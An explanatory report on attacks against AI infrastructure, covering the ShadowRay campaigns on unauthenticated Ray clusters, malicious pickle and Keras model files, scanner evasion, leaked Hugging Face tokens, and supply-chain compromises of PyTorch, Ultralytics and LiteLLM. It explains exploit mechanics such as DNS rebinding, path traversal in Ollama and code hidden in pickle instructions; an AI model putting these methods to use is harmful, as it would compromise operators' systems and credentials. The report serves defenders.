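# Attacks on AI training and serving infrastructure: ShadowRay and related exploits

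## How did attackers take over Ray clusters, and why was the flaw left open?

Training an AI model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. Both depend on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A large model needs more GPUs than fit in one machine, so developers network machines into a cluster that works on one job under central control.

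Clusters attract attackers partly because GPUs are expensive to rent. An intruder can use them for cryptojacking (mining cryptocurrency on someone else's machines without permission). The same machines often hold training data, passwords and access keys for other services, and the model's weights, which let anyone who copies them run the model.

The public catalogue CVE lists a flaw in the open-source framework Ray as CVE-2023-48022. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10 under a scheme called CVSS, in which the highest scores often go to flaws that allow remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run commands on someone else's machine over a network. The entry is also tagged "disputed", because people disagree about whether it describes a vulnerability at all. Attackers have used the flaw in two campaigns. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described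 the first, ShadowRay, in March 2024, and *ShadowRay 2.0*, by Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), reported its successor in November 2025.

### How Ray runs a job

Ray began at UC Berkeley, and the company Anyscale developed it. It now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts open-source AI software. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* lists Ray's uses as data processing, training and serving, on one machine to thousands. Anyscale says Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use it.

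A programmer marks the parts of a Python program that can run at the same time. Ray's scheduler sends each part to a machine in the cluster (a node) that has enough free processors or GPUs, and collects the results. Developers monitor and control the work through the Ray dashboard, a web page that shows the nodes and the jobs running on them. The Jobs API, which lets other programs submit work, uses the same network port. A job can be any command that the machine's operating system accepts.

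For most of Ray's history the Jobs API had no login. Anyone who could reach the dashboard's port could submit a job, and Ray would run it. The maintainers are frank about this in Ray's *Security* documentation: the software makes no distinction between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and an S3 bucket is storage on Amazon's cloud.)

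Such a system is easy to attack. Testers at the security firm Bishop Fox (2023) sent the Jobs API a web request containing a command, sent another to fetch the output, and got back the server's list of user accounts. The same access extends to every node in the cluster. On Amazon's cloud, it could also extend to the customer's rented machines and storage, because Ray's nodes had full permissions over them by default. Ray had an optional mode in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates, but even with it on, an administrator could not give one user fewer permissions than another.

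### Vulnerability or feature

Several researchers found flaws in Ray at about the same time. Bishop Fox reported three to Anyscale on 28 August 2023. Protect AI (2023), a company that rewards outside researchers for finding flaws in AI software, already had reports of two of these and published its own findings in November. The researcher Sierra Haex also reported flaws. These reports led to five CVEs. One flaw let an outsider run a command on the server by putting it in a web address, and SecurityWeek gave its severity score as 10, the maximum. Two let an outsider read files on the server, and another let an attacker send requests through the server to addresses they could not otherwise reach. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing login.

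In Ray 2.8.1, released on 1 December 2023, Anyscale fixed everything except the missing login. Protect AI's reporting platform had already closed two reports about the login because Anyscale said Ray was behaving as designed.

In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can already run code, and a bug that lets them do so by another route gives them no new power. Anyscale placed Ray's security boundary outside the cluster, in the firewall or private network around it, and held users responsible for keeping out untrusted machines, especially those on the public internet. It had considered adding a login but held back because it feared users would trust a "facade of security" and neglect the network. It granted that reasonable people could differ, and promised to add authentication in a future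 release as an extra layer of protection.

The argument is coherent, but if the other bugs gave an intruder nothing new, fixing them did little to protect an exposed cluster, because the intruder could still submit a job. Security therefore depended on whether users actually kept Ray behind a boundary.

Many did not, and Oligo Security argued that the dispute helped keep them unaware of the danger. The CVE Program takes no side on a disputed entry, but many scanning tools leave such entries out of their warnings. In March 2024, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, OSV, did not contain this one. Oligo uses the term "shadow vulnerability" for a flaw that attackers can exploit while the standard tools show nothing. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the CVE or the Jobs API. Oligo also pointed to ready-made deployment templates, and to Ray's own guide for Kubernetes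 (software that manages programs across a cluster), which had the dashboard listen on every network interface of the machine. Combined with port forwarding, that setting could expose the dashboard to the internet.

Oligo has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it sells a product that monitors software while it runs, which competes with the scanners it criticises. The point about the guides still holds, because it is hard to leave the boundary entirely to users when the official instructions open a hole in it.

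The OSV catalogue now includes the flaw as *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), still marked "disputed", but lists as affected only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two versions that Bishop Fox examined. A scanner that only matches version numbers against that list would miss the flaw in a cluster running a later release, even though the Jobs API kept working without a login for another two years.

### The first campaign

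The earliest attack Oligo could trace took place on 5 September 2023. It used a reverse shell, in which the victim's machine connects to the attacker and runs the commands it receives. This was eight days after Bishop Fox's private report and almost three months before the CVE became public. Oligo does not link the attack to the report, and an attacker did not need the report because submitting jobs is an ordinary Ray feature.

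Ray's dashboard displays a history of jobs that anyone can read if the dashboard is open, so Oligo's researchers could see much of what the intruders had run. The history shows them repeatedly copying password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords. Oligo also listed secrets that an intruder could reach, including credentials for production databases, keys for logging in to other machines in the cluster, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment service Stripe. It did not show that the attackers took each one. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. The researchers also saw a model answering a user's query in real time, and the company warned that attackers could steal or corrupt such models, but it described no case in which they had.

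The attackers' visible activity was cryptocurrency mining. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already had miners or reverse shells on them. Some miners ran only in memory and left no file on the disk. None of the 59 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged a script the attackers used to gain administrator rights. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings.

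Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. It based this on the clusters it had observed over a few weeks and on Amazon's rental prices, which ran as high as $858,480 a year for one GPU machine. It did not publish a machine count. Renting about 1,165 machines for a year at that top price would cost a billion dollars, and at ordinary prices it would take many more machines to reach that total. The estimate is weak evidence of what victims lost or what the miners earned.

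MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets. The entry cites only one source and closely follows Oligo's account, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

Anyscale responded to Oligo's findings by offering a tool that tests whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports, and warned that a clean result does not guarantee that every port is closed. The company described the victims' clusters as "misconfigured", and Ray still had no login.

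### ShadowRay 2.0

In 2025, a different group was using the same open interface under the name IronErn440. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the group may have started as early as September 2024. To find victims, the attackers sent small jobs to Ray dashboards across the internet. Each job only contacted an address the attackers were watching, which showed them which servers would run their code. When a job failed, they read the error messages in the dashboard's logs and corrected the next one.

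The larger novelty was how the attackers spread inside a cluster. Ray's scheduler has an option for running a task on a particular node. The attackers' code fetched the list of working nodes and used that option to run itself on every one. An intruder usually needs stolen passwords or a further flaw to move between machines, but these attackers needed neither because Ray's scheduler is designed to distribute code to every node.

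The code then measured the available processors and GPUs and claimed about 60 percent of them, which Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret as an attempt to avoid notice. It also gave its processes names that resemble ordinary parts of Linux. In one case the dashboard showed GPU use of 0 percent while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use, and the researchers concluded that a hidden miner was running. The attackers were less careful on several other clusters, where processor use reached 99 percent.

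The attackers delivered their script through GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code. Every 15 minutes, a scheduled task on each infected machine downloaded the current version from their GitLab project, so they could change the whole operation with one edit. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025, after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the attackers were using GitHub, a similar site. Their repository there went down on 17 November, and they opened another the same day.

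Lumelsky and Elbaz present the campaign as a case of AI attacking AI, based on the style of the attackers' scripts. The scripts contained tidy explanatory notes and pointless status messages of the sort language models tend to produce, and one comment reads like the answer to a request: "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well". The researchers call AI authorship likely, which seems fair. Using AI probably saved the attackers some time, but they got into the clusters the same way attackers did in 2023.

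The attackers' scripts killed other groups' miners, blocked rival mining pools and changed firewall rules to keep later intruders out. The scripts also stopped any process that used more than 25 percent of a processor, apart from the group's own miner. A legitimate training run would often exceed that limit, so a victim could lose work in progress as well as computing power.

### How many servers?

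Lumelsky and Elbaz give the number of Ray servers on the internet as "over 200,000" in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. Both figures count exposed servers, meaning servers that anyone can reach from the open internet, whether or not they have been compromised. Neither figure measures the size of the botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control). Lumelsky and Elbaz say that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but they don't say how large a portion. They add that some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers.

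It is also unclear how much the number of exposed servers grew. The article compares its figures with the "few thousand" exposed servers in the first investigation, but one of its chart captions describes 200,000 as a tenfold increase, which implies a starting point closer to 20,000.

An outside count from the time of the first campaign is far lower. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), published on 28 March by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 315 "affected" hosts worldwide. This too is a count of exposed dashboards. Censys could not tell which versions they ran, and it did not test whether anyone had broken in. It also found a login page on 77 percent of the hosts, although Ray had none. The pages may have belonged to protective software in front of Ray or to another program on the same host.

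Oligo's early figures are thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters. Both can be right, because a cluster contains many machines and may expose only one dashboard to the internet. Hundreds of clusters would also be roughly consistent with 315 dashboards if attackers had reached most of them. No published count establishes how many clusters either campaign took over.

### The login arrives

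Anyscale promised authentication in November 2023 and released it almost two years later, in Ray 2.52, on 21 November 2025. The release came three days after Oligo's report on the second campaign. Saglam (2025) announced the feature for Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. A token is a secret string that every node, and every program that connects to the cluster, must present. The announcement called the feature "opt-out", but users had to switch it on.

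That default soon received its own CVE. According to the history kept by OpenCVE (2025), CVE-2025-34351 appeared on 27 November with a score of 9.3, because a new Ray cluster was still open to anyone who could reach it. On 2 December the issuer withdrew it at MITRE's request, on the grounds that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. A week later, a conflict with CVE-2023-48022 was added as a second reason. The two reasons seem inconsistent, because if an open default is not a vulnerability under Anyscale's model, the older entry should not be one either, yet it keeps its score of 9.8.

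The default is now changing in stages. Version 2.59, which pepy.tech's *ray* dates to 2 October 2026, turns tokens on for local clusters, such as one started by a script on a developer's laptop. But according to Ray's documentation, when an administrator starts the head node, the machine that coordinates a cluster, Ray uses a token only if one already exists there. Otherwise it logs a warning and starts without authentication, so clusters of the kind that ShadowRay hit can still be left open. In version 2.61, a head node without a token will not start unless the administrator has explicitly turned authentication off. That version was not yet out on 29 November 2026, when the newest release on PyPI, the public store of Python packages, was 2.60.1.

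Existing clusters will be slow to upgrade. Version 2.53, released in December 2025, still accounted for 4.4 percent of Ray downloads in the quarter around the release of version 2.59.

Tokens do not expire, and an eavesdropper can copy them if they are sent over an unencrypted web connection. Ray's maintainers still advise against putting a cluster directly on the internet without encryption. To that extent, Anyscale's old worry about false confidence was reasonable. But a token would have stopped the attackers in both campaigns, who, by Oligo's account, sent jobs to an interface that had no login and did not get in by eavesdropping or guessing a secret.

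### An attack through the browser

Version 2.52 also fixed a separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that let a malicious web page run commands on the computer of a developer using Ray locally, even if nobody on the internet could reach that computer directly. This flaw weakens the argument that a boundary around the cluster is enough. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives it a score of 9.4.

A browser normally prevents a page on one site from communicating freely with another site. The attack gets around this with DNS rebinding. The attacker first points a domain name at a malicious server, then redirects it to the visitor's own machine, so the browser treats the local Ray dashboard as part of the attacker's site. Ray also tried to block browser requests by rejecting any whose User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers generally do. Firefox and Safari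 let a page's script change that header, so the check failed in those browsers but worked in Chrome.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, on 17 August 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies three days to act. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, urged users to upgrade and turn on tokens, because a malicious page cannot read or guess a token. A login was a direct defence against this attack, which could start from inside the boundary, though Anyscale had doubted in 2023 whether a login was worth having.

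At least one early attempt to exploit the flaw probably failed. In *RondoDox Botnet*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Godinho recorded a botnet trying it on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE was public but after demonstration code had become available. The botnet's requests had a User-Agent header beginning with "Mozilla", which Ray's old guard rejected. Its operators also sent the requests straight to servers on the internet, without a browser, which looks more like an attempt on the missing login than on the browser flaw. Godinho's observations end in February 2026, six months before CISA's listing, so later attackers may have done better.

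## How can a model file or a software package carry an attack?

Even when outsiders cannot reach a cluster, developers inside it download models that strangers have trained and install packages of ready-made code. Either can run an attacker's program with the permissions of the person who opens or installs it. The network boundary that Anyscale relied on gives little protection against this, because someone inside it downloads the malicious file.

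### What a pickle file does

A Python program holds its data as objects, which can be as small as a date or as large as a complete model. To save an object, the program converts it to bytes, and to use it again, the program rebuilds it from those bytes. Python's built-in format for this is called pickle.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. When a program loads the file, an interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions in order. Many instructions only supply data, such as a number or a piece of text. Others fetch a Python function by name and call it, because Python needs a function to build many kinds of object.

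For a saved date, the instructions are to fetch the function that makes dates, call it with the numbers 2026, 12 and 5, and stop. The weakness is that the file specifies which function to call. A similar file could name a function that writes to the disk and supply a file name and a line of text, so that loading it would create a new text file on the user's machine. ReversingLabs, a security company, built a harmless test file that did this. Loading a file that names a function for running operating system commands can start any program the user is allowed to run. The same thing can happen when a program accepts pickled messages over a network.

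Pickle became a common way to share models largely because it let developers store a model's weights, structure and settings together without designing a file format. PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for building and training models, relied on pickle to save and load them. The usual PyTorch model file is a ZIP archive with a pickle inside.

That was a reasonable choice while people mostly loaded their own files, but Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts more than a million models, made it normal to load files from other people.

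### Safer ways to load a model

Weights are only numbers, so a file can store them without including any function calls. Hugging Face developed the Safetensors format on that principle. A Safetensors file contains a description of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory.

A model's weights are useless without code that defines the model's layers and prepares its inputs, and users still have to get that code. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes weights-only sharing as shifting trust to other components. Datasets can also carry code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces an intrusion into the company's systems to a malicious dataset.

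Converting old models to Safetensors also carried a risk. Hugging Face ran a bot that converted PyTorch files, and it had to load each pickle to do so. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security startup HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model to attack this process. The weakness was in the converter, not the Safetensors format.

PyTorch kept pickle but restricted what it could do. With an option called "weights only", the loader is supposed to accept simple types of data, which BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* lists as dictionaries, lists and tensors (arrays of numbers). According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), however, a model file could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the option on. People who had followed the standard safety advice were exposed to this flaw, which has a severity score of 9.3. Version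 2.6.0 fixed it and made restricted loading the default.

Keras, another framework, has had a similar problem that does not involve pickle. A Keras model can include a Lambda layer, a small Python function that the model's author saved in the file. Newer versions of Keras have a "safe mode" that blocks such functions. But Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that Keras still loads files in its older format for compatibility, so an attacker can supply one of those instead.

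In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-1550, in the newer format as well. A Keras file lists the names of the components that the framework should assemble. The attack exploited how Keras looked up those names to run code during loading, even with safe mode on.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In the best-known search for such files, the software security company JFrog scanned new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day and counted about 100 malicious models. About 95 percent of them used PyTorch and the rest used Keras. JFrog published the results in early 2024 as *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*.

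JFrog is inconsistent about what it counted. It says the figure covers only models with "real, harmful payloads", but later says that most of the payloads were attempts by researchers and bug hunters to show that code would run. One such payload opened the calculator on a Mac. TNN Support's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a copy of an Ars Technica report, gives a more useful number from a JFrog email, which said that 10 of the models were "truly malicious".

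Even the most alarming case may not have been a real attack. A model called goober2 opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network. The first ShadowRay attackers used the same kind of outgoing connection. A second model had the same code with a different address, and a warning on its page not to download it. JFrog suspected that researchers were behind both, though it objected that a test should not connect to a real outside machine. JFrog then set up a decoy computer with fake secrets and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day and nobody sent a command. However, users complained about another model from the person who uploaded the second one, and Hugging Face blocked it.

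At the time, Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled suspicious ones "unsafe", but still let people download them. Its scanner, Picklescan, checked files against a list of dangerous functions. Such a list is always incomplete, and JFrog's team uploaded a test model that evaded detection by using a Python module the scanner did not flag.

In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Picklescan had not flagged. They evaded the scanner in a different way, which ReversingLabs named nullifAI. Each model's pickle instructions contained a reverse shell near the start and failed with an error soon afterwards.

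To find out why, the researchers took their harmless test file, which Picklescan correctly flagged, and inserted one invalid instruction just before the end. Picklescan now stopped with an error and gave no warning about the dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when it loaded the file, but only after writing the text file to disk. Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for threats, whereas Python ran each instruction as it read it.

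The two models were probably experiments as well. They used the 7z compression format, which PyTorch's ordinary loading function cannot open, so a user would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thinks this format is probably why Picklescan missed them, and the broken instructions were a second way to evade it. The company reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

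Scanners have continued to miss malicious files since then. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, September 2025) described a malicious file that the security firm had uploaded to a test page on Hugging Face, where none of the site's scanners detected it. The file could replace the model a user expected with one that an attacker controlled. Trail of Bits was promoting its own scanner, Fickling, which uses a list of permitted imports and treats all others as suspect.

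Once the attack using the Keras flaw was public, Hugging Face added rules from Protect AI that detected it, but Digregorio and colleagues report that other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later. Scanners also flag harmless models for containing a Lambda layer. PickleBall, a tool that works out which operations a model needs and blocks the rest, raised false alarms on more than 20 percent of harmless models.

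Digregorio and colleagues propose watching what a model does when it runs. Loading a model or answering a query normally involves a small, predictable set of requests to the operating system. A model that starts another program or contacts an unknown server stands out, whatever its file format. Their tool made no errors on 77,974 real models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study. This is a strong result against known attacks, but it doesn't show how the tool would perform against an attacker who had studied it and used only the requests it permits.

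It is unclear how common malicious models are. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a later JFrog count of 400 malicious models among more than a million, or less than 0.04 percent. If researchers' tests make up as large a share of this count as they did of the first, far fewer than 400 are real attacks. The count also excludes any malicious models that scanners missed.

### Stolen keys

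An attacker who uploads a malicious model under an unknown name has to persuade people to download it. Altering a model they already use is easier, but it requires the owner's access token, a secret string that programs use to log in to Hugging Face. Programmers sometimes leave these tokens in code they publish.

In November 2023, Lanyado, working for the security company Lasso, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for strings that looked like tokens and tested them against Hugging Face's API (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023). The search found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to accounts at 723 organisations. Tokens belonging to 655 users allowed writing as well as reading.

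Lanyado used write access to the organisation behind Meta's Llama models to create an empty test model there. The tokens gave similar control over the organisations behind Bloom and Pythia, two other open models whose files had been downloaded millions of times. Anyone with the tokens could also copy more than 10,000 private models and tamper with 14 popular datasets.

Hugging Face had announced that it was retiring tokens that belonged to a whole organisation. Lanyado found that only Hugging Face's Python library blocked these tokens from reading, and that after a small change to the library, an old token could still download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face closed that gap, and Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their exposed tokens on the day they heard. But when Tenable (2025), another security company, found a privileged token in a project's public code, it got no reply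 from the maintainers and advised treating all models from three Hugging Face organisations as untrusted.

On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to Spaces, its service for running users' AI applications. The company suspected that the intruder had seen some of the secrets stored there, which are the passwords and tokens that applications need to reach other services. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* notes that the company did not say how many people were affected.

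Hugging Face revoked the tokens it found among those secrets, told their owners, and reported the breach to the police and data protection authorities. It removed organisation tokens altogether, moved Spaces secrets into a dedicated key management service, and improved its detection of leaked tokens. It also urged users to switch to tokens with narrower permissions, which limit what a thief can do with a stolen token.

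### Packages and build systems

A model file usually needs PyTorch or a similar framework to run, which in turn depends on dozens of other packages. Most Python developers install these with a program called pip, which downloads them from PyPI, often in their newest versions.

In December 2022 an attacker registered the unclaimed name torchtriton on PyPI and uploaded a fake package under it. PyTorch's "nightly" releases, its daily test versions, needed a package of the same name that PyTorch kept on its own server. Pip gave PyPI's copy priority over PyTorch's, so it installed the fake one. This kind of attack is called dependency confusion. Linux users who installed a nightly version between 25 and 30 December could have received the fake package.

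The package collected the machine's name, its list of user accounts and its environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. It also took the keys used to log in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that normally translate domain names into addresses. PyTorch (2022) noted that the code ran only if a program explicitly loaded the triton part of the package, and that ordinary releases were unaffected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody else could register the new name.

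The next weakness was in the machines that test PyTorch's code. PyTorch uses GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs tests when someone proposes a change. Some of the tests ran on PyTorch's own machines, called self-hosted runners. GitHub's default setting required a maintainer to approve these runs only for people who had never contributed before.

In 2023 the researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan became contributors to PyTorch by correcting a typo. Their next proposal contained code that ran on PyTorch's machines without anyone's approval. PyTorch did not wipe the machines between jobs, so the researchers could stay on them and collect credentials from later jobs. They gained access to more than 93 PyTorch repositories and obtained keys for uploading releases. As proof, they added Stawinski's name to the title of a release. SecurityWeek reported that attackers could have used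 the method to put malicious code into PyTorch itself, though there is no sign that anyone did.

The pair reported the problem to Meta in August 2023. Meta paid them $5,500 and said in October that it considered the problem mitigated, but the researchers disputed this. PyTorch added other controls to its runners but did not adopt the simplest remedy the researchers proposed, requiring approval for every outside contributor.

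Attackers used a weakness of this kind against Ultralytics, an image-recognition package with almost 60 million downloads. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* says they got in through a previously reported flaw in GitHub Actions. They planted malicious code in a cache of files that the project's build process reuses. The public source code stayed clean, but the packages built from it on 4 December 2024 installed XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) says the malicious packages were available for more than 12 hours.

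Ultralytics published through Trusted Publishing, a system in which PyPI verifies the build service's identity and issues it a token that soon expires. PyPI also keeps a signed record of where each release published this way came from. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), investigators used these records to establish quickly that the first two malicious versions came from the official build process. But the records could not have alerted users to the attack, because they accurately showed that the official process had built the packages.

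Two more bad versions followed without such a record. The attacker had published them directly with a PyPI token that the project no longer needed but had never revoked. PyPI removed all four versions, and its staff began work on detecting tokens that are no longer in use.

### LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM is a package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, so the machines it runs on often hold valuable access keys. The attack on it in March 2026 began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Akamai reports that a group called TeamPCP stole a token through a badly configured GitHub workflow in the Trivy project and used it on 19 March. LiteLLM's release system relied on Trivy, which let the attackers obtain LiteLLM's publishing token. On 24 March they released two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. These searched each machine for credentials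 and sent them to a remote server. The attackers then did the same to Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. They were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes according to PyPI, but about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better, because at its estimate of roughly 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would allow only about 68,000. Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM knows how many machines lost credentials, and one machine or automated system can account for many downloads.

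PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs took the newest version automatically. It recommends lock files, which record a fingerprint of each approved package so that the installer rejects anything else, and a "cooldown", which makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age, such as three days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the bad versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Ultralytics, because PyPI dealt with them all in less than three days. It might not have stopped torchtriton, which was in circulation for about five days. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that lets them through.

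Both projects adopted Trusted Publishing after the attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt release system with isolated environments and stricter checks. On 21 October attackers compromised LiteLLM's release system again. They published version 1.107.0 on PyPI and as a container (a package that runs a program in partial isolation while sharing the host machine's operating system kernel). The malicious version stole credentials and installed remote-control tools. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), writing for the company, said the attacker had to get past several independent security controls.

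## Which other training and serving tools can be taken over through the network?

Like Ray, many AI tools are built on the assumption that only trusted people can reach them, but users put them on the open internet anyway. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) traces much of this exposure to how the software is designed and documented. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine by default. But the documented way to share a server is to make it listen on every network interface. The operator then has to supply the firewall, as with Ray.

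According to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, individuals and small teams with little security expertise often run these tools. Ordinary scanners that expect conventional version numbers can also mistake a vulnerable copy for a safe one, because some projects label their releases with build numbers such as "b7824".

### Exposed servers and recurring flaws

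A 2025 study by Hou, Han and colleagues, which Hammouchi and Lenzini cite, found 320,102 publicly reachable services for running language models, built on 15 frameworks. Many had no login or encryption. Those without a login were concentrated on the frameworks' usual ports, which scanners check first. The study did not measure how many of the services attackers had entered.

Hammouchi and Lenzini built a honeypot that imitates 14 AI services. It gives prepared answers and never runs anything a visitor sends. Over eight weeks between May and July 2026, a single server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, the first within hours. Most visitors only checked what was there. About 71 percent of the addresses sent just one request, and 64 percent of all requests asked for the front page or the list of models. Many addresses belonged to known scanning services.

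The honeypot also held fake credentials, which nobody used. This is weak evidence about credential theft, because the researchers had not planted the credentials where a thief would find them. They also warn that observing one server for a short period cannot show how common attacks are across the internet.

The flaws in these tools resemble one another. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 251 vulnerabilities disclosed since January 2024 in 18 projects, 232 of them with enough public detail to compare. The strongest patterns were:

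- 16 flaws in four projects that let an attacker exhaust a server's resources
- 13 flaws in four projects that let an attacker bypass access controls
- 11 flaws in seven projects that let an attacker make a server fetch an address of the attacker's choice
- 9 flaws in five projects that involved unsafe loading of model files

These add up to 49, about a fifth of the 232 flaws, so the repetition does not account for most of them.

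Developers can repeat a mistake without copying any code. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two tools for adapting existing models, both let a user name a model file on a web page and then load it without a safety check, though the code connecting the page to the loading step is quite different in each. Dong and colleagues built a tool that uses a known flaw to search for equivalent ones in related projects. It found more than 20 new vulnerabilities, 11 of which maintainers have acknowledged. Attackers can search the same way once a flaw is public.

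### Open dashboards, notebooks and databases

Attackers were mining cryptocurrency on machine learning clusters at least three years before ShadowRay. Kubeflow is a set of tools for running machine learning on Kubernetes. By default, only people inside the cluster could reach its dashboard, but some users changed a setting that exposed it to the internet. The dashboard lets a user start a new server and choose the container image (packaged software) it runs. In June 2020, Microsoft reported that intruders had installed the XMRig miner on tens of clusters through exposed dashboards.

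Microsoft reported a second campaign in 2021. The attackers started containers on many Kubeflow clusters at about the same time and mined cryptocurrency on both CPUs and GPUs. They used official images of TensorFlow, a common machine learning framework, so checking where the software came from would have found nothing suspicious.

Jupyter notebooks are even simpler to abuse. A notebook is a web page in which a programmer writes and runs code, so anyone who can open an unprotected one can run code on its server. Jupyter asks for a token or password by default, but some operators turn this off. In October 2023 the security company Cado described the Qubitstrike campaign, in which attackers used unprotected notebooks to install cryptocurrency miners and steal cloud credentials.

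The systems that support a model can also be exposed. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a ClickHouse database open to the internet without a login. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. Anyone who found the database could run any query and take full control of it. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. There is no public evidence that anyone stole the data, but Wiz found the database easily, so others could have found it first.

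### Ollama

In a study published in January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys counted about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts over 293 days. Fewer were probably online at any one moment. Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can use its models at the owner's expense.

Visitors who asked Hammouchi and Lenzini's imitation Ollama server for a particular model mostly named small open ones that run on consumer hardware, such as versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The researchers took this as a sign that visitors wanted cheap computing power, though they note that an Ollama server naturally attracts people who want such models.

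In June 2024, Wiz described a flaw in Ollama that let an attacker take over the whole machine. The flaw is CVE-2024-37032, known as Probllama. Ollama downloads a model in pieces, along with a list that identifies each piece by a digest, a string calculated from its contents. Ollama used the digest as part of the file name when it saved the piece, but did not check that it was a digest.

An attacker could therefore tell an open server to download a model from a site the attacker controlled, and put a file path where the digest should be. Ollama would save the piece at that path, outside its own folder. In the standard container, Ollama ran with full administrator rights, so it could overwrite almost any file. Wiz used this to plant a malicious library and add it to the system file that lists the libraries Linux loads whenever a program starts. The attacker's code ran the next time Ollama started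 a program to answer a query.

Wiz demonstrated the sequence but did not report an attack that used it. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34, in May 2024. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that the flaw could be exploited remotely only because the server was listening on every network interface.

Attackers have exploited a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images for AI training. The flaw, CVE-2026-133968, let users write files anywhere on the server without logging in, according to *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) by the security vendor Suriq. It was in the KEV catalog by late November 2026. Suriq advises upgrading to version 0.8.8.

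### Servers that run or fetch too much

Langflow lets people build AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen, including blocks they write themselves in Python. It had a web address that checked submitted code for errors without requiring a login. As part of the check, Langflow executed the function definitions in the code.

Python evaluates a function's default values when the function is defined, even though the body does not run until something calls it. A default value can contain a command, so an attacker could hide one there and have the Langflow server run it during the check. This flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a severity score of 9.8. Langflow began requiring a login for the check in version 1.3.0. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog in May 2025, and in June Trend Micro reported that attackers were using it to install Flodrix, a botnet program that can flood other sites with traffic.

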